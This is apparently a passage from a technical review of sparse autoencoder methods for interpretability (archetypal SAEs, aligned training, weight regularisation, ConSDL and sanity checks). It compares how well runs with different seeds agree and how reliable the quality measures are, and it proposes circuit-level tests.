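Groups postpone some of the analyst's work. If a group covered both $s$ and $c$, it would fire on every S word, including "short", but the analyst would still have to find $s$ inside the group to see that "say S" reads only the first letter. An edge from a group also needs one number per coordinate, which makes a graph harder to read.

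### Agreement that was there from the start

Fel and colleagues introduced archetypal SAEs for image models in 2025 to reduce seed dependence. The method groups the activations into clusters and requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres. If the rows of $C$ are the centres, the dictionary is $D = WC$, where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. A relaxed version allows each direction to lie a limited distance from such an average. Fel and colleagues reported that these dictionaries agreed better between runs.

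Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the agreement between runs came from their shared starting point. Each decoder direction was initially set to a cluster centre, and all runs used the same centres, so their decoders were identical before training began. The encoder's starting weights and the order of the data varied between runs.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs with and without each. The distance below is one minus the average cosine similarity of matched latents, so a lower distance means better agreement.

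| Dictionary | Distance, image model | Variance explained, image model | Distance, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared centres as start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared centres as start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

Ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the shared centres agreed more closely with each other than the archetypal ones did, and reconstructed the activations better. When the archetypal runs on Pythia-160M instead started from different random weights $W$, the distance between them fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the constraint slowed the runs' convergence in this setting.

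Cosine similarity was also a misleading measure of agreement. It compares angles from the origin, so vectors that share a large average look alike. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (3, 0), is subtracted. For the cluster centres in Pythia-160M, the average similarity fell from 0.36 to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation. Fel and colleagues' paper describes a preprocessing step that would remove the problem, but their public code omits it.

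The new experiments cover one category of images and one layer of one language model, with settings taken from the original code, so the constraint could help elsewhere. But the original comparison can't show that it does. Starting every run from the same point makes an analysis repeatable, but publishing the dictionary would do that too. Agreement between runs is evidence about the data only if the runs could have ended up with different latents. The PaliGemma dictionaries that all began as copies of Gemma Scope have the same weakness.

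### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose their own remedy in *Aligned Training*. They start from the observation that in ordinary SAEs, many latents have an encoder row $u$ unrelated to their decoder direction $d$, with $\langle u, d\rangle$ near zero. For a latent to rebuild the activation $z\,d$ alone, its encoder row must return the coefficient $z$, which without biases requires $\langle u, d\rangle = 1$.

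Aligned training enforces the condition for every latent. It learns a free vector $v$ and computes the encoder row as

$$u = v + \frac{1 - \langle v, d\rangle}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\, d,$$

which adds just enough of the decoder direction to make the product 1. This adds no setting to tune and almost no computation.

In 65,000-latent dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, aligned runs agreed better than ordinary ones throughout training. Reconstruction also improved, and the share of dead latents, which never fire, fell to nearly zero (from about 20% in ordinary SAEs with 4,000 latents and a sparsity penalty). The drop in dead latents may explain some of the improved agreement, because the measure averages over all latents and dead ones probably stay close to their random starting directions. On a test of removing an unwanted concept, aligned dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B did slightly worse than ordinary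 ones up to an L0 of about 110 and better above it.

The condition allows any amount of absorption. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, the parent has encoder row $s - \delta c$ and decoder direction $s$, and the child has encoder row $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta s$. Each latent's encoder row and decoder direction have a product of 1 for every $\delta$. The condition also allows both pairs of axes in the earlier example of two dictionaries for one plane, because any unit-length latent whose encoder row equals its decoder direction meets it. Aligned training therefore does not remove basis ambiguity in general, even though it makes runs more alike.

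### Fewer latents, more agreement

A simpler remedy adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the training loss. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* tests this on TopK SAEs for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. With this penalty, the share of live latents that recurred in all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, by a strict criterion that compares both encoder and decoder.

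The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents; at $k = 40$, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of latents shared between seeds therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller increase than in their share of the dictionary. Smaller dictionaries usually agree better between seeds, and the researchers suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary. They had not run the comparison that would settle this, against an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents.

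They also report that pushing the model along a latent's direction had the expected effect in 13.0% of trials for the regularised SAE, compared with 6.3% for the ordinary one. However, these rates exclude latents without a usable description. All 300 latents sampled from the ordinary SAE received one, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised SAE did. If the excluded latents count as failures, the regularised SAE's rate falls to 8.0%.

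For circuit analysis, the lost latents could matter more than the improved agreement between seeds. If a concept's latent dies in every seed, all the resulting graphs omit that concept, and comparing them won't reveal the omission.

### Solving for the coefficients

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, attribute these problems to the encoder. An ordinary SAE must estimate all the coefficients in one step, and training then adjusts the decoder to fit those estimates. Their method, consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation, it solves for the coefficients that minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, in about 30 iterations. It then recalculates the nonzero coefficients without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage the penalty causes, and updates the decoder. An extra loss term pushes apart latents that fire together and have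 very similar directions.

On artificial data with known concepts, an SAE with 3,072 latents learned nearly all the right directions, but its encoder's coefficients had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true ones. Solving for the coefficients with the same decoder raised the correlation to 0.98. In a TopK SAE with about 9,000 latents that had learned mostly wrong directions, solving for the coefficients left the correlation at 0.05. Because better coefficients don't correct a dictionary that has already learned the wrong directions, ConSDL uses them from the beginning of training. It recovered the true concepts almost perfectly in all 16 artificial settings, including several where ordinary SAEs failed.

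On two image models and two small language models, matched latents from ConSDL dictionaries trained with different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84. This is 17.6% higher than the average of six other methods, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. The coefficients of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.78, 13.3% higher than the best alternative. For the widest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, ConSDL took about ten times as long as TopK to train and 22 times as long to apply.

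One of the six alternatives was the Matryoshka SAE. In the widest dictionaries for CLIP, an image model, it had the lowest agreement of all seven methods:

| Method | Average cosine similarity between matched latents |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.27 |
| TopK | 0.56 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 |

The most successful remedy for absorption can therefore make seed dependence worse, at least in an image model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise notes that nesting keeps the early latents general but does not ensure that they reappear in another training run.

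ConSDL has no protection against absorption. Suppose its dictionary contains $s$ and the merged direction $(s+c)/\sqrt2$. For "short", the solution with the lowest loss uses only the merged latent, and after the recalculation the reconstruction is exact, so the decoder has no error to correct. The term that separates similar latents doesn't apply, because the two latents never fire together. The artificial data could not reveal this problem, since each concept occurred independently of the others.

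Wider ConSDL dictionaries also split concepts. For CLIP, one golden retriever latent in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a large one, including latents for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Choi and colleagues regard this as the discovery of finer concepts. The six latents fire on different parts of the same images, which supports that interpretation, but the team did not test whether CLIP itself uses the finer distinctions.

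### Good scores without the right concepts

All of these remedies rely on indirect measures of quality, because nobody knows the true concepts in a language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests how informative these measures are.

The first experiment used activations generated from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. The SAEs had the correct width and L0. When some concepts were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but BatchTopK recovered only three concepts.

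The test included only one of the methods in this section, the Matryoshka SAE, which failed. However, the concepts had no hierarchy, so there was no absorption for nesting to prevent. The directions were also unusually crowded. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude, compared with 0.02 in Gemma-2-2B. Even so, an SAE can clearly explain 70% of the variance, as the Matryoshka SAE for Gemma-2-2B did, and still miss most of the concepts.

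ConSDL passed a related test by its developers, which used up to 16 concepts per dimension instead of 32. It is still unknown whether aligned training, weight regularisation or subspace-aware SAEs would pass the original test.

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose latents could learn very little. One version froze its decoder directions at their random starting values, and another let each direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or above. The second version did almost as well as a fully trained SAE. With JumpReLU, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAE. With BatchTopK, descriptions of its latents scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It was also at least as good at editing a single fact, such as a city's country, without changing others.

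The second version is only partly random, however, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it did noticeably worse on reconstruction (58%) and editing (0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74). It still matched the trained SAE at classifying text with a single latent in one setting. Much of the evidence that the remedies preserve or improve the quality of latents comes from similar classification and description scores, so small gains on these scores mean little.

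These controls would show low agreement between seeds if each run froze its own random directions. If two runs froze the same random directions, they would agree perfectly without having learned any of them. Archetypal SAEs have a less extreme version of this problem.

Independent starts remove that problem, but different seeds can still absorb a concept in the same way. If they did so in the four-concept experiment on absorption, the average cosine similarity with the true concepts would still be high, at 0.93, although the merged latent would have a similarity of only 0.71 with its concept. The parent's decoder direction would be exactly right, so comparing directions would not reveal that the parent fails to fire.

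Choi and colleagues provide the best evidence for using agreement as a measure. Across their artificial settings, agreement between decoder directions had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, and the corresponding correlation for coefficients was 0.99. But their concepts were independent, so the runs didn't include the kind of hierarchy that can lead to absorption. The team also says that agreement doesn't establish recovery.

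Agreement can rise while a dictionary gets worse, because duplicate latents make it easier to find a match. In ConSDL's own experiments on CLIP, removing the term that separates similar latents raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.85, but the dictionary then contained thousands of near-duplicates and only 55% of its latents were usable.

### No test on circuits yet

These experiments score dictionaries, and none compares circuits built with and without a remedy. None of the eight measures in SAEBench scores a circuit. Korznikov and colleagues also left out transcoders, the dictionaries used to build most attribution graphs.

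A better dictionary doesn't automatically give a better graph. An edge, as Ameisen and colleagues define it, depends on the target latent's encoder row, and ConSDL has no encoder. An analyst could work out an equivalent row from the decoder, but it would depend on which other latents are active. For example, if two latents have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first latent's equivalent row is (1, 0) when only it is active and (1, −0.75) when both are. An earlier latent that writes (0, 1) would have an edge of 0 to the first latent on one prompt and −0.75 on another, even with the same dictionary and model.

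Researchers could use existing tools to test whether absorption causes gaps in circuits. If it causes the gaps in the circuit for words beginning with "E", for example, a Matryoshka SAE for the same layer should reduce them.

Splitting could be tested on the order variable in GPT-2 small. In the toy model of over-splitting, an SAE with only two latents learned the correct directions, so a Matryoshka SAE with a very small innermost level might represent the order variable without splitting it. Comparing this SAE with Makelov and colleagues' supervised dictionary would show whether it did, and editing the SAE's latents for the variable would show whether they still affect which name the name mover selects.
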